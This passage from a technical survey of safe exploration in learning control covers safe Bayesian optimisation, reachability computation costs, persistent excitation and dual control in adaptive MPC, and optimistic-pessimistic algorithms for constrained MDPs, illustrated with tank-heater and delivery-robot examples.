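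With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the agent never violates a limit and comes close to the best achievable performance in finite time. The remaining performance gap depends on a tolerance that the noise keeps above zero. The agent can also miss good policies that it could reach only by first trying possibly unsafe ones, just as SafeOpt cannot jump across a range of dangerous gains. Prajapat and colleagues tested the method on car-racing and drone-navigation tasks.

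This guarantee covers all states and all updates at once, which makes the intervals wider. For a single unknown force, they extend

$$B + \sqrt{\ln\det(I + \sigma^{-2}K) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

standard deviations either side of the mean, where $B$ limits how rough the function can be. If $B = 2$, the determinant term is 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 6 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 in the quadrotor flights. The designer also has to know $B$, which *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) says engineers cannot at present derive from their usual knowledge of a system.

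Tokmak and colleagues estimate this bound from data instead, by generating random functions that fit the measurements and checking how rough they are. They used this to tune policies in simulations and on a real inverted pendulum. Their proof assumes that the true function's roughness comes from the same distribution as the random functions' roughness. Other versions of SafeOpt assume only a limit on the function's slope, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that Menn and colleagues used one of these versions to tune a car's steering controller.

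SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, starts from a cautious policy known to be safe. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches a safety budget, the cautious policy takes over. For instance, with a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.4, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 0.5 but not one with 0.7. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, with high probability. This guarantee is weaker than the hard limits of Prajapat and colleagues. Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on real hardware. The proof assumes that the model's error bounds contain the true dynamics. Their experiments used neural networks to model the dynamics, and a designer can check this assumption for a neural network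 only empirically.

Some of the newest methods have not yet been tested on hardware. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) combines a linear model with a learned correction. It reports no violations on two benchmarks, including a system of three connected tanks, but leaves physical experiments to future work.

### Limits of dimension and computing time

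The computation needed for reachability on a grid grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the two variables of the quadrotor experiments require 10,000 grid points, and four variables require 100 million. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes a direct calculation for ten variables as intractable. It reduced the computation time to 3.3 minutes on average with several shortcuts, including starting from an earlier solution and adapting the grid.

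Faster hardware and software have since made small problems practical during operation. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, report these times on a single workstation graphics card:

| State variables | Grid points per variable | Total grid points | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 40,000 | 7 ms |
| 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 9 ms |
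| 3 | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 0.92 million | 16 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms |

The problems differ, so the time does not depend only on the number of points. But a drone with two state variables would no longer have to wait 2 seconds for a new safe region, so it would spend much less time relying on an outdated one. Weekly and Bayen have not yet shown this in a learning system. Their closed-loop demonstration used the solver to assign simulated firefighting drones to fires, not to override an unsafe controller. They also stress that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A full quadrotor model has 12, and with 31 points for each, the calculation would take more than 400 years at the speed in the fourth row.

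Schoellig and colleagues note that fitting a Gaussian process typically takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. To reduce this time, agents that learn during operation can keep a selection of the data, or update the model only when its predictions become too inaccurate.

Designers can also avoid computing the whole safe region. A control barrier function is a formula whose value must not fall too fast, and the controller can check this one step ahead. The check takes little computation, but for nonlinear systems a suitable function is hard to find and usually certifies only part of the true safe region. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a backup plan that leads to a small region already known to be safe, and changes the learner's action only if no such plan exists. This replaces the grid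 with an optimisation problem at every step, similar to the one in MPC.

A neural network can approximate the safe region in more dimensions than a grid can, though Weekly and Bayen point out that the result is harder to certify. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tested a learned region for a vehicle model with eight state variables on a full-scale car. The network takes the road boundary, friction and disturbance size as inputs, so the controller can adapt the region to new conditions without recomputing it. The car stayed within its lateral limits in every session of adversarial driving and autonomous racing, with accelerations close to 1 g. But the method does not learn the friction or the disturbance bound from driving data, so shrinking these uncertainties would require a separate estimator.

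## Getting the data that shrink the set

An uncertainty set shrinks only when the agent collects informative data. In the tank example, an observation at $x = 0.1$ gives an interval for $a$ ten times as wide as an observation at $x = 1$ does. A controller whose task is to hold the tank at $x = 0$ therefore collects less informative data the better it performs.

Random disturbances help a little. Under the feedback $u = -0.5x$, with the true $a = 0.5$, each state equals the last disturbance. If the disturbances are uniform, the state is on average 0.05 away from zero, and the set needs roughly 20 times as many steps to reach a given width as it would at $x = 1$. Without disturbances, the tank would stay at zero and the set would never change.

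### How caution can prevent learning

Suppose the agent knows that $a = 0.5$, but the heater's efficiency $b$ could be anything from 0 (broken) to 2. The tank is at $x = 0$ and the target is 0.5. An agent that minimises the worst-case distance from the target has no reason to heat, because if $b = 0$ the distance is 0.5 whatever it does. (These distances omit the disturbance, which adds 0.1 to every worst case.) If the objective also penalises heating, even slightly, the best worst-case input is $u = 0$. But then the next state does not depend on $b$, so the agent learns nothing about the heater and makes the same choice next time.

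One test is enough to break the cycle. Suppose the true value is $b = 1$ and the agent applies $u = 0.2$, which is safe because even $b = 2$ leads to at most 0.5. It measures 0.22, so $b$ lies in [0.6, 1.6]. The next time the tank is at zero, the input that minimizes the worst-case distance is about 0.45, and that distance has fallen from 0.5 to 0.23.

Some tasks avoid this trap. An agent that tries to heat the tank to its limit spends its time near $x = 1$, where it gets good data about $a$ without deliberately exploring.

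### Persistent excitation

Control engineers have a precise condition for data that are informative enough. Let $D_t$ be the matrix that multiplies the unknown parameters in the prediction at step $t$. For the tank with both $a$ and $b$ unknown, it is the row $(x_t, u_t)$. The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length $N_u$ and constants $\beta_2 \ge \beta_1 > 0$ such that, for every starting time $t$,

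$$\beta_1 I \;\preceq\; D_t^\top D_t + D_{t+1}^\top D_{t+1} + \dots + D_{t+N_u-1}^\top D_{t+N_u-1} \;\preceq\; \beta_2 I .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\preceq$ means the inequality holds in every direction. If the parameters are wrong by a vector of length 1, the squared changes in the predictions over the window add up to at least $\beta_1$ and at most $\beta_2$. The upper bound keeps the states and inputs from growing without limit. The lower bound prevents a wrong model from making almost the same predictions as the true one for a whole window.

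Lu and colleagues use the lower bound in their convergence proof. If a model is at distance $\epsilon$ from the truth, its prediction must differ from the true model's by at least $\epsilon\sqrt{\beta_1/N_u}$ at some step in the window. A disturbance at that step eliminates the model if it is closer than this difference to the relevant point on the boundary of the disturbance set. When only $a$ is unknown, five steps at $x = 1$ give $\beta_1 = 5$ and a difference of $\epsilon$, while five steps at $x = 0.1$ give $\beta_1 = 0.05$ and a difference of only $0.1\epsilon$.

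With several unknowns, large movements are not enough to identify them all. Under the feedback $u = -0.5x$, the tank follows $x_{t+1} = (a - 0.5b)x_t + w_t$, so the data depend on $a$ and $b$ only through $a - 0.5b$. The models $(a, b) = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.75, 1)$ both give 0.25, and no amount of data collected under this feedback can separate them. The two tests described earlier, with $u = 1$ and $u = -1$ from $x = 1$, give information about $a$ and $b$ separately. Their matrices sum to $2I$, so $\beta_1 = 2$.

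### Adding random inputs

The simplest remedy is to add a small random number to every input. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Persistent Excitation Conditions* (Lu and Cannon, 2022) proves that linear feedback with such noise provides enough excitation on average. The proof assumes that the inputs can influence every state variable and that different parameters always give different models. The designer chooses the noise, so this works even if the natural disturbances don't reach every part of the system.

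However, the noise makes the controller track its target less accurately and may push the system over a limit. To keep the system within its limits, the designer can treat the noise as another bounded disturbance and leave room for it. If the tank's largest safe input is 0.25 and the noise lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the planned input must not exceed 0.20. The limit then holds, but the agent gives up 0.05 units of input on average while the noise continues. A later section on regret covers how long the noise is worth this loss.

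### Requiring or rewarding excitation

A planner could instead choose informative inputs itself, by including the lower bound as a constraint, but this constraint is not convex. In a convex problem, the average of two permitted plans is always permitted, and fast solvers rely on this to find the best plan. Suppose only $b$ is unknown, the window is one step long and $\beta_1 = 0.16$. The constraint is then $u^2 \ge 0.16$, which permits inputs of 0.4 or above and inputs of −0.4 or below, but nothing in between. The upper bound is convex, since $u^2 \le \beta_2$ permits a single interval.

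Lu and colleagues replace the lower bound with a linear condition around a reference plan, which is the previous plan shifted by one step. For a reference input $\hat u$, the condition in this example is

$$\hat u^2 + 2\hat u\,(u - \hat u) \ge \beta_1 .$$

The left side is smaller than $u^2$ by $(u - \hat u)^2$, so every input that meets the linear condition also meets the original one. With $\hat u = 0.5$, the linear condition permits inputs of 0.41 or more, so the planner loses the range from 0.40 to 0.41 and all the negative inputs. If the reference input is zero, the condition becomes $0 \ge 0.16$ and no input satisfies it.

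Choosing $\beta_1$ is also hard, because a small value has little effect and a large one may leave the planner without a solution. Lu and colleagues therefore let the planner choose $\beta$ and subtract $\gamma\beta$ from the cost, where the weight $\gamma$ sets the importance of learning. This reward only changes which safe plan the controller selects, so the tube still enforces all the limits.

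In the simulation described earlier, the box after 100 steps was 16.6 per cent of its initial size with the reward, compared with 18.3 per cent without it, and the reward raised the computing time by about a tenth. Adding a fixed requirement to the homothetic design of Lorenzen and colleagues did not help, as the box ended at 18.5 per cent instead of 18.3. The computing time also tripled to 0.95 seconds, partly because the controller had to solve the problem again whenever the requirement was infeasible. In a longer run with the reward, the box shrank unevenly. It was at 12.8 per cent after 100 steps, 11.1 per cent after 500 and 1.5 per cent after 1,000.

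The reward does not guarantee persistent excitation, because the controller applies only the first input of each plan. It can schedule an informative input for later and postpone it again every time it replans.

Lu and Cannon's 2022 design closes this gap. It adds random inputs only beyond the last optimised step of the plan, where the terminal set leaves room for them. At each step, the controller builds a reference plan by shifting the previous plan forward and adding a new random input at the end. It then looks for a new plan with at least as much predicted excitation as the reference, and follows the reference if a check on sampled states suggests that the new plan falls short. The controller can therefore replace a random input with one that better serves the control objective, but only if the data are likely to be at least as informative. Lu and Cannon prove that the set shrinks to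 the true parameter values with probability 1 if the disturbance bound is tight. The proof is of little use for predicting how long this takes, because the guaranteed level of excitation in their example was only about $10^{-11}$.

Lu and Cannon (2023), in *Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation*, simplified the method by removing the excitation constraints from the optimisation and keeping only the check. The controller compares the excitation of the two plans across 20 randomly drawn combinations of a model and a disturbance sequence. They tested it on a simulated system with four state variables and three unknown parameters, whose disturbance could not excite all the states. The set kept shrinking with the check, but without it the set stopped shrinking except just after steps 200 and 400, when Lu and Cannon moved the system to a new state.

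Probing worsened performance only slightly in this simulation, although the controller fell back on the reference plan at 84 per cent of the steps. In a second test, which moved the system to a new state every 20 steps, it fell back at only 32 per cent of the steps. The cost in that test rose slightly faster during learning when the controller used the check. Lu and Cannon then froze each controller's set as it stood after 200 steps and compared the controllers again. The worst-case cost was 5 per cent lower for the controller that had probed. The check took about 5 milliseconds per step, compared with 13 for the planning problem.

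### Dual control

Persistent excitation requires information in every direction, whether or not the agent can use it. Dual control, which Feldbaum introduced in 1960–61, accounts for both how an input moves the system and what the agent will know afterwards. In principle, dynamic programming finds the best compromise between the two by considering every possible future measurement, but this takes far too much computation for most systems.

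The controller in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020) uses an approximation. For each input it considers, it predicts the next measurement from its current best estimate of the parameters. It then works out which models would be consistent with that measurement and computes the worst-case cost over those models for the first few steps of the plan.

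In the heater example, suppose the agent's estimate is $b = 1$. Its largest safe input is 0.45, because if $b$ were 2, that input and the largest disturbance would bring the tank exactly to 1. If the measurement matched the prediction, only values of $b$ between 0.78 and 1.22 would remain possible, and the worst-case distance from the target would fall from 0.5 to 0.11, which gives the agent a reason to heat that it lacked before.

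The prediction may be wrong, so Parsi and colleagues never rely on it for safety. The controller computes two tubes for the same inputs. One covers every model in the current set and must satisfy all the limits. The other covers only the models predicted to remain in the set, and it affects only the controller's objective. A wrong prediction can therefore waste effort on a useless test, but it can't cause the system to violate a limit.

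On a system with two state variables, two inputs and two unknown parameters, a passive controller, which updates its set but ignores the value of information when planning, had a total cost of 6.04. The cost fell to 4.49 when the dual controller used the predicted set for two steps of its plan, and to 4.21 when it used the set for five. The passive controller had made little use of the second input because its effect was uncertain. The dual controller's optimization problem is no longer convex, and the average solving time rose from 0.04 seconds to between 0.9 and 1 second. These figures come from a single starting state.

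The 2020 method can also overestimate how much a test will shrink the stored set. As the tank with two unknowns showed, a diagonal strip can cut a square in half and still leave the smallest box around the remaining half unchanged. A planner that relies on the strip therefore plans for a reduction that won't appear in the stored box. To account for this, Parsi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation*, include the actual update rule in the planning problem. They ran 500 simulations with random parameters and disturbances, with the system following a changing target for 100 steps. The table gives the costs for one of these runs and the average computing times.

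| Controller | Tube | Cost in one run | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Faces move separately | 184.8 | 4.1 s |
| Dual, exact update | Faces move separately | 63.0 | 6.8 s |
| Dual, approximate update | Homothetic | 47.3 | 6.1 s |
| Dual, exact update | Homothetic | 43.5 | 10.5 s |

In this run, the passive controller fell into the trap described above, leaving its inputs unused at first and staying far from the target until the data that arrived anyway had reduced the uncertainty. The dual controllers deliberately moved away from the target for a few steps to learn about the system, and made up for it later. All four controllers stayed within the limits. Over the 500 runs, the dual controllers generally had lower costs than the passive one, though Parsi and colleagues report a few high-cost runs in which the initial estimate was far from the truth.

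In the heater example, an agent that wrongly estimates $b = 0$ predicts that any test will confirm the heater is broken. It therefore expects $b = 0$ to remain in the set after a test, so the worst-case distance stays at 0.5 and the agent again sees no reason to heat. An excitation guarantee that does not depend on the estimate would make the agent test the heater anyway.

Researchers are still working on how to combine deliberate exploration with safety. The method of Prajapat and colleagues, described in the previous section, is one example. *Auto-Optimization with Active Learning in Uncertain Environment* applies predictive control to active learning. Two more recent papers, *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) and *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026), address safe dual control.

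### When ignorance does no harm

In the 2020 comparison, the passive controller and the dual controller with the two-step prediction ended up with sets of similar size. The dual controller still did better because it had learned more about the parameter that most affected performance. Set size is therefore a poor measure of how much more the agent needs to learn. If all the remaining models have the same best policy, more data cannot improve the agent's decisions.

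Suppose the tank's $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and the task is to stay as close to zero as possible, with no penalty for heating or cooling. The best feedback is $u = -(a/b)x$, which here is $u = -x$. An agent that already uses it learns only the difference $a - b$, which is zero. It can't tell (0.5, 0.5) from (0.4, 0.4), but it doesn't need to, because the best feedback is the same for both. An agent that uses $u = -0.5x$ learns only $a - 0.5b$, so it can't tell (0.5, 0.5) from (0.75, 1). The best feedback for the second pair is $u = -0.75x$ rather than $u = -x$, so the agent doesn't know how to improve.

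Whether the remaining uncertainty is harmless also depends on the task. If the same tank later has to stay at 0.5, the right steady input is 0.5 for the model (0.5, 0.5) but 0.75 for (0.4, 0.4). A dual controller that plans only for its present task gains nothing from learning the difference in advance, whereas persistent excitation would already have revealed it. Neither method helps with events that never occur while the agent is learning, because no input produces data about them.

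## Optimism about reward and pessimism about safety

Dual control gives a cautious agent a reason to explore, but it takes a lot of computing time. Reinforcement learning has a method that needs less computation, called optimism, in which the agent evaluates each policy under the most favourable model still in its uncertainty set. Policies it knows little about then score well, so it tries them. Either the reward is as high as the favourable model predicted, or the data rule out that model and the agent stops favouring the policy.

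Optimism about safety would be a bad idea, because the agent would find out that an action is dangerous by taking it. But the agent can use the same uncertainty set for both reward and safety, judging reward by the best model still in the set and safety by the worst.

Suppose a delivery robot's usual route earns a reward of 0.5 per trip and has a 5 per cent risk of a collision. The average risk must not exceed 10 per cent. The robot has never tried a certain shortcut, and its uncertainty set allows any reward there from 0.2 to 0.9 and any risk from 0 to 40 per cent. If it were pessimistic about both, it would never leave its usual route, while if it were optimistic about both, it would always take the shortcut and could collide on up to 40 per cent of its trips. A robot that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety assumes the shortcut earns 0.9 and takes it as often as the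 worst-case risk permits. If it takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its worst-case average risk is $0.05(1-p) + 0.4p$, which stays within 0.1 for $p$ up to 1/7. If data from those trips narrow the shortcut's risk to between 3 and 20 per cent, $p$ can rise to 1/3. Once the upper end falls to 10 per cent, the robot can take the shortcut every time.

This limit applies to an average that includes the robot's random choice of route, so a single trip on the shortcut may still carry a 40 per cent risk.

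### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process has a cost as well as a reward for each step. Write $V_r^\pi(\theta)$ and $V_c^\pi(\theta)$ for the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$ over an episode of $H$ steps if $\theta$ is the true model, and $\tau$ for the cost limit. An agent that knew $\theta^*$ would maximise $V_r^\pi(\theta^*)$ subject to $V_c^\pi(\theta^*) \le \tau$. An agent with the uncertainty set $\Theta_k$ in episode $k$ can instead solve

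$$\max_\pi\ \max_{\theta \in \Theta_k} V_r^\pi(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta \in \Theta_k} V_c^\pi(\theta) \le \tau .$$

When coverage holds, every policy that satisfies this constraint is safe, and no policy's reward is underestimated. As the set shrinks around the truth, both estimates approach the true values from above.

Many algorithms adjust average estimates instead of searching the set. After $N$ visits to a state and action, the estimated reward and cost are each within about $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$ of the truth with high probability, where $Z$ grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The agent adds one multiple of $\beta$ to the reward as a bonus and another to the cost as a penalty, and both halve when the number of visits quadruples.

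Later sections return to two related ideas. In linear control, agents sometimes reduce their optimism. In robust learning, an agent can be optimistic about its own policy and pessimistic about an adversary's, as in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

### OptPess-LP: start from a policy known to be safe

At first the penalties may be so large that no policy passes the constraint. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, deal with this by giving the agent a strictly safe policy $\pi^0$, whose expected cost $c^0$ is known and lies below $\tau$. In each episode, their algorithm OptPess-LP does the following:

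1. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all the data so far. It adds $\alpha_r\beta$ to each reward and $(1 + H|S|)\beta$ to each cost, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The second multiple is large because it also has to cover errors in the transition probabilities.
2. It computes the expected cost of $\pi^0$ with these penalties. If the result is at least $(\tau + c^0)/2$, it runs $\pi^0$ for this episode.
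3. Otherwise it considers all policies whose penalised cost is at most $\tau$, uses a linear program to find the one with the highest reward including the bonus, and runs that policy.

In the early episodes $\pi^0$ may fail the pessimistic test even though it is safe. Running it produces data about the states it visits, so its penalty shrinks. When it passes the test in step 2, it does so with a margin, so policies close to it are also permitted and the agent can begin to explore.

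With probability at least $1-\delta$, OptPess-LP keeps the expected cost within the limit in every one of $K$ episodes. Its regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau - c^0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K} \;+\; \frac{H^5|S|^3|A|}{\min\{\tau - c^0,\ (\tau - c^0)^2\}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The second term covers the episodes spent on $\pi^0$. The first comes from the bonuses: each policy can earn less than its optimistic estimate by an amount proportional to $\beta$, and adding up terms like $1/\sqrt{k}$ over $K$ episodes gives something proportional to $\sqrt K$. Earlier algorithms that were optimistic about both reward and cost also had regret of order $\sqrt K$, but their total violations could grow at the same rate.

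The proof requires the optimism to outweigh the pessimism. The best safe policy may fail the pessimistic test because it visits states the agent has little data on. A mixture of that policy and $\pi^0$ passes, but it may collect less reward. The bonus has to make up the difference, so $\alpha_r$ is $1 + 4H/(\tau - c^0)$ times the multiple used for costs. With ten steps per episode and a margin $\tau - c^0$ of 2, $\alpha_r$ is 21 times that multiple.

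These formulas make the agent extremely cautious. In a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, a limit of 3, a safe policy with a cost of 1, and $\delta = 0.05$, an agent that plans for a billion episodes has to run $\pi^0$ for about 35 million of them before the switch, even if $\pi^0$ always visits the same states. Halving the margin would raise that to 140 million.

### Without a known safe policy

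If the agent knows that some policy has cost $c^0$ but not which one, it can no longer guarantee zero violations. For this case, Liu and colleagues propose OptPess-PrimalDual, which is optimistic about costs as well as rewards. To remain cautious, it tightens the cost limit to $\tau - \epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. It also penalizes cost and increases the penalty weight whenever the estimated cost exceeds the tightened limit.

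The regret is still of order $\sqrt K$, and the total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on $K$. But in this total, episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it. The constant is also enormous. In the small problem above, the proof allows for violations during roughly the first 40 billion episodes.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) counts violations more strictly, since a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. It also assumes only that an unknown safe policy exists, so it accepts violations during exploration and bounds their total.

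### DOPE: optimism about the model as well

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it ran its safe policy for very long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the reward bonus and the cost penalty, and also lets the planner pick the most favourable transition probabilities in the uncertainty set.

This could be dangerous, because a model that is favourable for reward may also understate the cost. Bura and colleagues prove that switching from the chosen model to the true one can raise the expected cost by no more than the penalty already added, so the policy is still safe. DOPE runs the known safe policy for a preset number of episodes, then solves the combined problem in every episode. Its regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$, which is 10 with 100 states.

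One of their simulations streams media from a wireless base station to a device. The agent tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty, but may use the fast service for an average of only five of the ten steps. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the limit. DOPE's regret began to flatten while OptPess-LP's was still rising in a straight line. Regret flattened soonest for an algorithm that was optimistic about costs, but that algorithm broke the limit by a wide margin during learning.

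### Changing the degree of optimism over time

Some agents move between optimism and pessimism instead of applying each to a different quantity. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train two neural networks to predict the distribution of a policy's return. The agent's estimate is the average of the two predictions plus $b$ times their disagreement. The estimate is pessimistic when $b = -1$. Moskovitz and colleagues count $b = 0$ as optimistic because such networks tend to overestimate returns.

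A bandit algorithm, which learns the best of several options by trial and error, picks $b$ at the start of each episode. Its feedback is the episode's return minus the previous episode's return. If the return improved, the bandit becomes more likely to choose that $b$ again.

In simulated locomotion tasks, fixed optimism did better than fixed pessimism for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and worse for the one-legged Hopper. The adaptive agent matched the better choice in both. After a million steps it scored 13,144 on HalfCheetah, compared with 9,566 for TD3, the pessimistic algorithm it extends. Predicting whole distributions accounted for part of this gain, raising the score to 11,170 on its own. During training, the agent grew more optimistic on one task and more pessimistic on another. On a third, it grew more pessimistic until about halfway through, then more optimistic.

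The method gives no safety guarantee because it has no safety cost or limit. Its pessimism is meant to correct overestimated returns. If a robot falls during an optimistic episode, the bandit only receives a lower return, after the fall. In OptPess-LP, by contrast, only data about costs and transitions can loosen the safety test, however high the returns are.

The bandit also tunes optimism slowly. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the bandit gets one signal per episode, and reports that it failed to find the moderate pessimism that helps on two locomotion tasks. The paper instead adjusts the pessimism after every optimisation step.

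### Larger problems

OptPess-LP and DOPE are impractical for large problems because they solve a linear program whose size grows with the number of states. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, assume instead that transitions, rewards and costs depend linearly on a list of known features, so the computation does not grow with the number of states. The best earlier algorithm for such problems took time of order $K^H$ and still violated the limit.

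Their agent also starts from a known safe policy. It runs this policy only while its uncertainty about the policy's safety exceeds half the policy's safety margin. In a simplified version with one step per episode, they prove that the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically with $K$. In all other episodes, the agent uses a policy that weighs an optimistic estimate of reward against a pessimistic estimate of safety, and it finds the right weight by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. The safety limit holds in every episode with high probability, and regret is of order $\sqrt K$. However, the regret bound grows with the number of features to the power 2.5, so doubling the number of features makes it almost six times as large.

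SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, applies the same principle with neural networks. It is pessimistic about safety, falling back on a cautious policy when the predicted cost reaches a budget. The agent acts optimistically in simulation, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. If a simulated action would trigger the fallback, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would still have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback wherever it can earn more without it. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which leads it to collect data that will enlarge the set of safe policies.

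Wendl and colleagues prove a regret bound for SOOPER of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$ over $N$ episodes, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can still reveal about the dynamics. The bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, so it is informative only for quite smooth dynamics. It also covers performance during learning, whereas other methods separate exploration from performance. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, first expands a pessimistic safe set for a limited number of steps and then follows a near-optimal policy.

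In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained a starting policy on one version of the dynamics and let SOOPER continue learning on another. SOOPER's cost stayed within the limit throughout learning in all five, and no competing method that also met the limit clearly outperformed it. They averaged costs over batches of 128 trajectories, so single trajectories may have exceeded the limit. They also ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car's average reward roughly doubled, and its average cost stayed within the limit.

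SOOPER's pessimism parameter sets how much the networks' disagreement adds to the predicted cost. On a task in which a cart swings up a pole, larger values made the agent keep to the limit more reliably but slightly reduced its reward. The value required by the safety proof is hard to use in practice. It is 5,940 with a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1, a confidence width of 2, and costs and kernel values up to 1. A disagreement of 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the predicted cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1.

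Too much optimism can also hurt. SOOPER spent too long exploring when its exploration bonus was large, though it failed to enlarge its safe region when the bonus was small. It triggered the fallback less often as training went on, so its excess caution fell. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings from the simulation, costs stayed high on two tasks because the agent no longer learned which actions would trigger the fallback.

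### Where the first safe policy comes from

All the guarantees of zero violations depend on the starting policy. In the experiments with DOPE, Bura and colleagues computed this policy by solving the true problem with a limit five times stricter. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but a real agent could not use it because it would need the model it is trying to learn.

Wendl and colleagues obtained starting policies in more realistic ways. For most tasks, they trained a policy in a simulator with randomly varied physics and penalised it where the variants disagreed. For another, they used two million recorded transitions. They also trained a policy for the real car from about ten minutes of driving data, but they collected those data with the simulator-trained policy, so they still had to trust an earlier policy.

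SOOPER's proof requires the starting policy to meet the limit under every model in the initial uncertainty set. The policy is therefore robust for that set, but if the simulator's variants do not include the real car, the first episode may already be unsafe. Testing the policy on the real system does not avoid this problem. If an episode's total cost has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 400 episodes to measure the policy's expected cost to within ±0.1, and an unsafe policy would break the limit in all of them.

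A good starting policy can also speed up learning. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal and compared a starting policy trained for the larger goal with a hand-written policy that only brakes. Both policies kept the agent safe when used as fallbacks, but the agent learned more slowly with the braking policy. On a harder version of the task, SOOPER reached near-optimal performance from three starting policies with different degrees of caution. Bura and colleagues found that less conservative starting policies slightly lowered DOPE's regret.

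### How its safety margin enters the bounds

The starting policy's margin $d$ is the gap between the limit and its expected cost. It determines how much risk the agent can afford while exploring. If an untested policy could exceed the limit by $e$ in the worst case, the agent may choose it with probability at most

$$p = \frac{d}{d + e}.$$

For the delivery robot, $d = 0.05$ and $e = 0.3$, which gives the one trip in seven. If the usual route had a collision risk of 9 per cent, $d$ would be 0.01, and the robot could try the shortcut on only one trip in 31. With no margin, it could never try the shortcut.

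Such a robot might do better to look first for a safer route, even a slow one. If its new fallback were a detour with a 1 per cent risk, it could take the shortcut on almost one trip in four. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, build this idea into an algorithm called MA-OPS. It computes an optimistic estimate of the largest margin $\rho$ that any policy could have and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy it has found. When the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, it stops searching and uses that policy as its fallback. During the search it mixes each candidate with the original safe policy, so the expected cost stays within the limit with high probability.

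The table shows how the bounds depend on the number of episodes and the margin when the margin is below 1. It omits logarithmic and other factors.

| Algorithm | What the agent must know at the start | Violations of the expected-cost limit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A policy with margin $d$ | None | $\sqrt K/d + 1/d^2$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | That a policy with margin $d$ exists | Bounded total | $\sqrt K/d + 1/d^2$ |
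| DOPE | A policy with margin $d$ | None | $\sqrt K/d + 1/d^2$ |
| Kitamura and colleagues | A policy with margin $d$ | None | $\sqrt K/d + 1/d^2$ |
| MA-OPS | A policy with margin $d$ | None | $\sqrt K/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$ |

For $d = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.1$ and a million episodes, the first four expressions give 110,000 and the last gives 11,000. The omitted factors differ between algorithms, so these numbers show only the effect of the margin.

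Kitamura and colleagues listed as an open question whether the $\sqrt K$ term must depend on the margin. Zuo and Stradi prove that it must in their setting, where an adversary may change the losses between episodes. They show that no algorithm that respects the limit in every episode can improve on either term for MA-OPS by more than logarithmic factors.

The second term comes from a case with two attractive actions, one safe and one unsafe, where the agent does not know which is which. Until it finds out, it may choose them with a total probability of only about $d/\rho$. Each try provides evidence proportional to $\rho^2$, so an episode provides about $d\rho$ on average, and the agent needs about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to tell the actions apart. Until then, it mostly follows its starting policy and incurs the full loss of reward from being cautious.

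## Learning online when part of the ambiguity must stay

So far, the uncertainty set has represented what the agent doesn't yet know, so the agent could in principle shrink it to a single model. But many agents train in one environment and work in another. A warehouse robot may learn in a clean test hall and then work on a customer's dusty floor. It can't learn how much the customer's floor differs by measuring the test hall, however precisely.

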